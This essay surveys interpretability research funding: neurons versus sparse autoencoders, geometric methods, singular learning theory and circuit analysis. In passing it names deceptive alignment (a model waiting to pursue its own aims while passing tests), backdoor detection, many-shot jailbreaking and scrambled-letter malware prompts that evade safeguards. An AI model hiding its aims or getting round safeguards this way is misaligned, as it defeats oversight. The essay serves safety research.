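The model's own neurons may be a cheaper alternative to dictionaries. Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because interpreting neurons looked hopeless. In 2023 Anthropic gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Each neuron has two "poles" because its positive and negative outputs can mean different things. Cammarata now estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

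Whether a neuron has one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the passages that activated the neuron, but they make sense to someone who watched it develop during training. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata gives a similar explanation for the famous neuron that responds to cats and cars, which is that both contain a V shape. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure changes with the thresholds and should not be taken as precise.

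The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be right, just as a person can know what most words in a language mean and still not follow an argument.

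Some measurements support Cammarata. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also generated descriptions of neurons that let a second model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though comparing against random text made the task easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. If that holds generally, researchers can get one of the main benefits of a dictionary without training one.

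The number of important neurons grows with model size. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each one is clear. A method that summarises many neurons in a few features could therefore help, provided the summary keeps what matters.

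Other evidence comes from what neurons do rather than what activates them. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron they studied is active for two seemingly unrelated concepts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and adds the word "John" in both cases.

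Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons on practical tasks. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons therefore have much the same weakness as SAEs in detection, but they are already part of the model and don't need separate training.

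It is too early to conclude that neurons have made dictionaries obsolete. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this research was originally meant to explain and anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that seems easy to interpret on ordinary text may not be on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety. Dictionaries also cover more of the network. Anthropic trained its 34-million-feature SAE on the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, so the SAE could pick up information from layers that don't contain this kind of neuron.

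### What another grant should buy

Arb Research listed the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", so a proposal for a slightly more accurate SAE can probably find money elsewhere. The comparison of eight designs also suggests that it would achieve little. Smith and colleagues recommend instead that researchers take a known fault, work out why it occurs, change the method and check that the fault has shrunk. Absorption is a good candidate because a safety monitor that fails to respond to particular inputs is dangerous, and average scores will not reveal the failure.

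Funders could also support work on making SAEs cheaper. The Alignment Project asks whether researchers can get similar value from SAEs for a fraction of the cost or effort. Smith and colleagues would accept somewhat worse dictionaries if they were much cheaper, at least for practical uses. They also point out that researchers can use one model's dictionary to look for faults in data meant for another model. The public dictionaries may be enough for that purpose, and a funder could pay to maintain them without paying to train more.

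A more speculative grant would fund preparation for future models. Labelling features by the words that activate them may stop working if models do much of their reasoning in activations instead of text. The Alignment Project also suggests trying sparse methods on superhuman chess programs and biological models, whose features may correspond to concepts that no human has. Success with SAEs there would be better evidence about advanced AI than finding another feature for a familiar concept, such as French or the Golden Gate Bridge.

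The grant most likely to change a funder's mind would pay for a direct test of whether SAEs help researchers find problems in a model. Several teams would investigate the same model for the same number of hours, one using SAEs, one using neurons, one using written descriptions of activations and one with no access to the model's internals. The organisers would count the problems each team found and confirmed, and would count the cost of training the dictionary against the SAE team. That team should also check its findings against a second dictionary from a separate training run. The test would need to cover several models, because one lucky find could decide the result on any single model.

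Funders should stop paying for new dictionaries if teams using neurons or written descriptions find as many confirmed problems for less money. They should renew their support if SAE teams repeatedly find serious problems that the other methods miss, even if SAEs remain worse than probes at detecting known concepts. Lower reconstruction error should not count as a reason to renew. A useful result may come sooner from a labelling study that inneratom-ai is planning, which will test the 90% claim. If the figure is much lower, the original reason for building dictionaries will look stronger again.

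## The case for funding nonlinear and geometric methods

Researchers who study geometry think SAEs have trouble because some features are curves or surfaces, and a dictionary of separate directions cuts each one into many pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that this would account for several known faults. Two training runs can cut the same curve in different places and so produce different dictionaries. Steering with a single entry pushes the activation off the curve, and an entry that covers only a short stretch is hard to label by itself. If they are right, a funder should pay for tools for finding whole curves and surfaces.

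### How many directions it takes to make a circle

Suppose a feature can take any value around a circle of radius 1, like the hour hand of a clock. An SAE has *n* evenly spaced entries for it and switches on one at a time. If a point lies at an angle *θ* from the nearest entry, the squared error is sin²*θ*. This error is largest halfway between two entries, where *θ* is 180/*n* degrees. Keeping the largest error under 10% takes 10 entries, under 1% takes 32, and under 0.1% takes 100.

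Three entries spaced 120 degrees apart are a far more compact solution, and can reproduce every point exactly if two of them are active at once. But the training objective penalizes each active entry. The last column below shows the average error plus a penalty of 0.1 per active entry.

| Entries | On at once | Worst squared error | Average squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
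| 7 | 1 | 0.188 | 0.064 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

The exact solution has the highest loss, so an SAE with spare entries can lower its loss by dividing the circle more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows this in small SAEs trained on points from a circle. The SAEs spread 4, 8 or 24 entries around the circle, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens.

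They worried that a large dictionary might use up its entries on common curves and never reach the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants. In one of their simulations, a single curved feature took so many entries that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. This problem arises when *β* is smaller than *α*, where the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*) and the error on a curve falls as *n*^−*β* when it gets *n* entries. The simulation set *α* at 0.5. The circle in the table has a *β* of about 2, since a tenfold cut in error takes only about three times as many entries, so a plain circle would do little harm. Surfaces with more dimensions need many more entries and could be worse.

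Nobody knows *α* or *β* for a real model. Michaud and colleagues also found that their SAEs soon stopped splitting up a shape if its points varied in distance from the centre, as the weekday activations do. Their study examines how SAEs handle curves, so it doesn't show whether models use curves.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on real activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The SAEs preserved curves for concepts such as years and colours but spread each curve across more entries than its dimensions required. Among the entries for years, some responded to the final digit and so came on once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher reading one entry at a time could easily miss that they belonged to a single timeline.

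### Evidence that models use these shapes

Engels and colleagues tested whether their circles affected the models' answers. They gave models 49 questions about weekdays and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. They then moved a model's position on the circle to a different starting day and replaced the rest of that activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the new day, so the circle alone was enough to set the starting day. GPT-2, an older model, also has the circle but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a shape that seems suited to a task and still do the task badly.

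The most complete causal evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to count the characters so far in the line, compare the count with the line width and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. The model detects the end of a line by rotating the curve for the line width against the curve for the current count, so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain.

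Deleting the main dimensions of the counting curve seriously hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the count in one prompt with the average activation for another count. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions. Together these tests are strong evidence that the model uses the curve.

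Gurnee and colleagues also report that the geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time and is much harder when nobody knows in advance which quantity the model is tracking. They made little progress when they first tried probing and swapping activations without looking at the dictionary features. At least in this case, they needed a dictionary to find the curve, which is a reason to fund geometric methods alongside dictionaries instead of replacing them.

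The evidence for steering along curves is weaker than it first appeared. Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along their activation curves closely matched differences in the model's output, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for people's ages, compared with 0.89 and 0.36 for straight-line distances. Steering along the curve also moved the model's answer through neighbouring days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump. But they steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Moving an activation halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

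So the arrangement of the seven days affects model behaviour, but there is little evidence that the points between them mean anything. Days may be a poor test case because there are only seven. Bhalla and colleagues report smooth changes when they steer between colours and between temperatures, and Gupta and colleagues suggest running the same checks on colour.

### Shapes that a model has but does not use

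A flexible nonlinear probe can also learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Researchers guard against this with a selectivity control, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model doesn't encode the random labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Suppose a nonlinear probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 93% and 60%. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the model, despite the lower score.

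The equivalent control for a circle is to shuffle the days and see whether the probe can still fit them. The circular probe that Engels and colleagues used could come fairly close for many wrong orders, because it has five adjustable numbers for each coordinate and only seven days to place. But the evidence for the circle doesn't depend on that probe. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest round trip through the average activations for the seven days visits them in calendar order. There are 360 possible round trips, so this is unlikely to be luck.

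Even a genuine shape may play no part in the computation a researcher is studying. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, represents the days of the week as a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it works out three days after Friday by adding ordinary numbers and converting the total to a day. When they copied the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps round to. Copying the state from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to produce 14. They detected the weekday circle with probes at the word for the starting day. But at the point where the model does the sum, they could reliably detect the circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer had begun to emerge at layer 18.

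The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, whether the question is about days, months or hours. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving activations around these circles, although they had to exaggerate the movement tenfold. A researcher who stopped at the most visible circle would have found a real structure but misunderstood the calculation. Funders should therefore ask for an intervention as well as a selectivity control. The intervention should be restricted, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can match a network to almost any algorithm.

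### Curves that fit in small flat spaces

A sceptic could accept these curves and still doubt that they call for nonlinear methods. A circle lies in a flat plane, and the line-length curve nearly fits in six dimensions out of thousands. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, and say they call them nonlinear only because each needs more than one dimension. If most curves are like this, it may be enough to make the fairly modest change of letting a dictionary's entries be planes and other low-dimensional spaces as well as single directions.

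Several groups are building such dictionaries. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes one for vision models that groups entries into blocks and limits how many blocks are active. With the same penalty of 0.1, a single block covering the plane of the circle would have no error and a loss of 0.1. Separate entries only approach that loss when there are about 100 of them. Harvard CRISP's *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence* describes two other designs. MP-SAE picks entries one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones did not, and can recover concepts arranged in a hierarchy. SpaDE is for concepts that no flat boundary can separate, or that need different numbers of entries. Harvard CRISP reports what these dictionaries can extract, but it reports no test of whether models use the recovered shapes.

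Researchers may be able to find these shapes using existing dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues took an ordinary SAE and grouped its dictionary entries by whether they tended to switch on together or exclude each other, after allowing for how common each one was. This recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a previously undescribed one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround, but it costs little because public dictionaries already exist.

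Even a dictionary of blocks may fail to capture some shapes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent the mean and spread of the numbers they predict. The two quantities form a surface that researchers can't rebuild by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. Interventions that followed this surface gave better control over the model's behaviour, so the evidence is causal. So far it covers only numerical settings, where researchers know which two quantities to vary.

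### Belief states and computational mechanics

Most geometric researchers find a shape first and then ask what it is for. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how systems store and process information, lets them calculate the shape in advance. For example, a source of text might have three hidden states, A, B and C. A good predictor can't observe the current state, so it keeps a probability for each. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they correspond to a point in a triangle. With no information, the point is in the centre, at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the next symbol is twice as likely under A as under B or C, the point moves to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Over many symbols, the possible points form a pattern, sometimes a fractal.

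In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on data from a process like this. As *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts, they found a linear copy of the predicted pattern, including its fractal structure, in the network's activations. This largely avoids the problem of flexible probes, because the researchers knew what shape to look for and could find it with a linear map. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how the network's architecture distorts the ideal pattern.

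These results are hard to extend from small networks to useful ones. Researchers can calculate the pattern because they designed the hidden process themselves, but nobody knows the process behind ordinary text. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also points out that a theory of the ideal predictor doesn't predict how a network will handle sequences that were not in its training data. Much of the worry about AI safety concerns unfamiliar inputs. A match between the predicted and observed patterns is also only a correlation until someone intervenes on the observed pattern.

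Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex to pursue this work. Its early funding was small. Shai mentioned $30,000 in commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in a comment listed on his profile, *Adam Shai*, on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. The Astera Institute was supporting Simplex by August 2025, according to Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025). Simplex hopes the theory will also explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

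### Singular learning theory and the Timaeus grant

Singular learning theory instead studies the geometry of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss depends on every weight in the network. Researchers picture it as a landscape in which training moves downhill, and they study the ground around the low points.

The local learning coefficient measures how fast the region of low loss around a solution shrinks as the loss limit falls. In a network with just two weights, *a* and *b*, a loss of *a*² + *b*² forms a round bowl. The area where the loss stays below a small level *ε* is π*ε*, so lowering *ε* a hundredfold shrinks the area a hundredfold. A loss of *a*² alone forms a long valley, whose width is proportional to the square root of *ε* and shrinks only tenfold. The coefficient is the exponent of *ε*, which is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the valley. A lower coefficient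 indicates a simpler solution, because fewer weights need exact values. Researchers track it during training to see when a model acquires new structure, or measure it on one type of data to see how the model handles that type.

Timaeus, a research organisation announced in October 2023, was set up to develop this theory. *Timaeus's First Four Months* acknowledges that it was unclear at the start whether anyone could estimate these quantities in large models. *Timaeus in 2024* reports that the organisation's researchers confirmed key predictions of the theory and extended their tools to models with billions of parameters.

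Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to fund four projects and received $80,680, about 12%, according to its *Final update and close-out* (2026). Grants from UK AISI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the organisation going.

| Proposed project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evaluations based on understanding a model | Main project unpublished; some ideas went into a paper on compression that UK AISI funded |
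| Detecting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) | Not built; someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
| Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment | A position paper, then a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on biases in reward models |
| Many-shot jailbreaking (breaking a model's rules with many examples) | Not done; Timaeus studied related questions elsewhere |

The grant looks disappointing against the original plan, but Timaeus had far less money than it asked for, and it dropped the first project partly because other researchers had published some of the same ideas. The successful backdoor detector is modest evidence that the proposal was good. Larger funders paid for most of the work, so it is hard to say how much the Manifund money contributed.

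Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a nonprofit that Timaeus's researchers founded in May 2026 with members of UK AISI's alignment team. A job-board profile, Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, puts its initial funding at $160 million. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders say they expect different lines of theory to benefit from being in the same building. Resolution has a wide portfolio, so not all of its budget is for singular learning theory. Still, the theory now has a well-funded home, and another small general grant would probably add less than it would have in 2024.

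### What a funder would get for $1 million

Goodfire doesn't need funders' money. The Information reported that OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*). The price doesn't show that OpenAI favors geometric methods, because The Information also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*).

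The field has few independent checks. Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana worked on both the Harvard dictionaries and Goodfire's main geometry papers. Michaud and Gurnee both contributed to the original study of circular days before working on the later Goodfire and Anthropic papers. Good researchers often move around a young field, but as a result, several findings that look separate come from overlapping teams. Gupta and colleagues, who are outside this group, used open models to complete the most damaging test of the weekday circle during a fellowship that lasted one quarter of 2026.

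Recent grants give an idea of what alignment projects cost. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, put $1 million into four projects at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At the top rate, that would fund all four for about 18 months. The same amount would cover only one or two grants of the average size that UK AISI made through the Alignment Project.

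Funders could reasonably spend about $300,000 on six short studies, assuming $50,000 each. These would repeat the weekday checks on quantities that really are continuous, such as colour, temperature and age, and would steer at both early and late layers. Another $500,000 would pay for two 18-month academic projects. One could train a block dictionary on a language model and compare it with an SAE of the same size, scoring both on how well they predict the effects of interventions. The other could look for a curve that matters for safety. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* (2026) suggests a good candidate, the model's belief about whether someone is testing it.

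The remaining $200,000 could pay for a blinded contest in which one team trains models to track a hidden continuous quantity and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. This would test the main weakness that Gurnee and colleagues identified, since nearly all the best-known curves represent quantities researchers already had in mind. A funder should hold off on a second million if geometric teams don't find the hidden quantity more often than teams with an ordinary SAE, or if most of the supposed curves turn out to be separate points.

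## The case for funding circuits and causal explanation

Feucht and colleagues had to intervene on Llama's calculation to learn that it does not use its circular representation of the weekdays to add days. Circuit and causal researchers build their work around such experiments, and the most ambitious researchers want to explain everything a model does.

### Why aim for full understanding?

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that full understanding is worth pursuing even though less ambitious methods produce useful results sooner. One reason is that a model that shares its developers' aims may give the same answers on every test as a model that is waiting for a chance to pursue its own. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they can lead the programmer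 to the wrong explanation. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who open one often find that several of their assumptions were false.

Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a new system than those who know only that it has worked so far.

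Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which randomises everything that should not matter if the explanation is right. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to tighten them. This approach creates an incentive problem, because a paper that explains a familiar behaviour to a higher standard looks no more impressive than the one before it.

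Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader argument for curiosity-driven work in response to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had decided to organise its research around proxy tasks. He argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

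Another participant in that discussion replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Someone else pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI dangerous. I think Ngo's argument is a good reason not to reject an application merely because it lacks a plan for impact, but it doesn't favour circuits over geometry or any other basic research. Newton and Darwin were also chosen as examples because they succeeded, so we can learn little from them about how often such work fails.

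### Removing and swapping parts

A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a capable model continues with "Mary". In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of the model by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many texts, then measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. In activation patching, as in the weekday swaps, the researcher replaces the part's output with its output on another prompt, such as one in which Mary gives John the apple. Patching has the advantage of using only values that the part would really produce.

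In 2022 Wang and colleagues used such experiments to find a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It consists of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name. The result was a landmark, but the circuit is complicated for such a simple behaviour, and each head contains 64 channels. The circuit also doesn't explain the MLP layers, where the model's neurons are.

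Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when they patch everything outside the circuit:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", and "nothing" means that every part has been patched. Suppose the gap is 4 for the whole model, −4 with every part patched and 2.4 for the circuit. Then *f* is 6.4/8, or 0.8.

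Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare ways of finding circuits. One of its scores averages the distance between *f* and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect. Randomly chosen circuits score about 0.75. The best all-round method, a fast approximation to patching, scored 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B on the task with names, but it did worse on difficult school science questions, scoring 0.22 for Llama. These scores measure how well a method locates the important connections, not whether anyone understands what those connections do.

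Patching every connection exactly should have been the most accurate method. It scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

Self-repair is one reason that removing parts of a model one at a time can mislead. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the preference for "Mary", and head B adds 2.5 points only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the preference by only half a point and removing B doesn't change it, so neither looks important, but removing both lowers it by 3 points. The GPT-2 circuit has backup heads of this kind, as well as negative heads that lower the preference for the correct answer. A researcher who removes parts one at a time can therefore miss much of what a model does, and there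 are far too many combinations to test them all.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs start from a dictionary instead of whole attention heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its entries therefore stand in for a computation, whereas an SAE's describe a single activation. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a second, more readable model.

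For a given prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. If "Texas" has strength 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep the most influential ones, group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

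*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) maps how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A user who saw only the answer "Austin" could not have known that the model had worked out the state along the way.

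The graphs leave much of the model's computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. For a smaller 18-layer model, the readable replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts selected to exclude easy predictions. On one representative prompt, 80% of the important inputs within the graph came from features rather than error nodes. A stricter score, which counts only complete explanations, was 61%.

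The graphs' largest gap is that they don't explain attention. When Claude was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature for text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Error nodes can be just as much of an obstacle. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why Claude refused. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people trying to get round a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

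Even a good graph covers only one prompt. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire, compare the graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that transcoders, like SAEs, can break a curved shape into many separate features.

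The same review reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for open models, and users of Neuronpedia have since made more than 7,000 graphs. Starting this kind of research is also cheap. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which comes to less than $12,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Researchers' time is the greater expense, because they have to read the graphs.

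### Training a model that is easier to read

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid these approximations by changing the model itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

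They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

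The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists provides the best evidence for Gao's claim that understanding lets people foresee failures. Part of the model counts opening brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 give 0.01, which is less than one bracket gives in a short list. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so knowledge gained from an artificial model carried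 over to normal ones, though this is a single example involving brackets.

Gao and colleagues picked three tasks to study closely because the tasks looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuit for strings was less messy than the other two. The parts of the bracket circuit that they describe have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other parts that they don't describe have 1,217 more.

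Scaling is the main obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which also studied small models, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but does not show that large ones would be.

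Gao and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the wrong quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. A bridged model trained only on examples of deception or refusal might be affordable even where a full copy is not.

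Parameter decomposition, another young method, starts with an ordinary model and splits its weights into simpler components, so that only a few matter for any one input. Consider a layer that turns (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). It is the sum of two components:

1.5 × (*a* + *b*, *a* + *b*) and 0.5 × (*a* − *b*, *b* − *a*)

A researcher can delete the second component without changing the output when *a* equals *b*, and can do the same with the first when *a* is the opposite of *b*. Every individual weight belongs to both components, so reading the weights one by one would not reveal them. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents the method as a scalable alternative to dictionaries, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in such optimism. If the method works, researchers could read existing models without paying to train sparse ones.

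### Does the model follow the algorithm?

A researcher can always tell a plausible story about a circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents causal abstraction, a formal test, as a guard against such just-so stories.

Mueller and colleagues applied this test to carrying in addition. In 17 + 25, the units make 12, so a person carries a one and gets 42. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a model has a "carry" signal, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 32. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps in Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer for each method.

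| What the researchers tried to find | Directions trained for the purpose | The model's own dimensions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to an easy science question | 99 | 100 | 94 |
| The position of that answer among the options | 84 | 82 | 67 |
| The carried one in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 |

SAE features did no better than the model's own dimensions, which adds to the evidence that circuit researchers may not need dictionaries. The low scores for addition suggest that Llama doesn't add quite the way people do on paper, which fits the finding by Feucht and colleagues that it represents sums on several circles. Because the method can give a reasonable guess a low score, it is more useful than one that confirms every guess.

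That protection disappears if researchers allow any mapping between the algorithm and the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it. The central assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and write back whatever activation produces the desired answer. Because the mapping does the computation, researchers learn nothing about the network from the test.

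The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, and finding it might have required an impossible amount of data. But Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible mappings on the task with Mary and John, and these mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only after a model had finished training, so they still distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

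The practical answer is to restrict the mapping, but the right restriction depends on how models store information. A linear test is fair if features lie along directions, but it may reject a correct explanation if some lie on curves, as researchers who take the geometric approach argue. Causal tests alone therefore can't settle the dispute between the other approaches.

This also makes the latest benchmark results harder to interpret. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report substantial gains on MIB from methods with nonlinear mappings. Part of the gain could come from the mapping rather than from a better account of the model. The organisers could check this by running every entry on a randomised copy of each model. Only three teams entered the contest to find circuits, and only one entered the contest to find variables such as the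 carried 1.

### Rohin Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that full understanding is a sensible goal, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Gao could reply that people need only be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. Shah responds that a complete answer would still have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong, which would again require understanding all the detail.

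A more modest goal would be explanations that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those other methods provide. Shah used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. Shah also asks why anyone would call this goal ambitious. Gao and colleagues concede part of this in their paper, acknowledging that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

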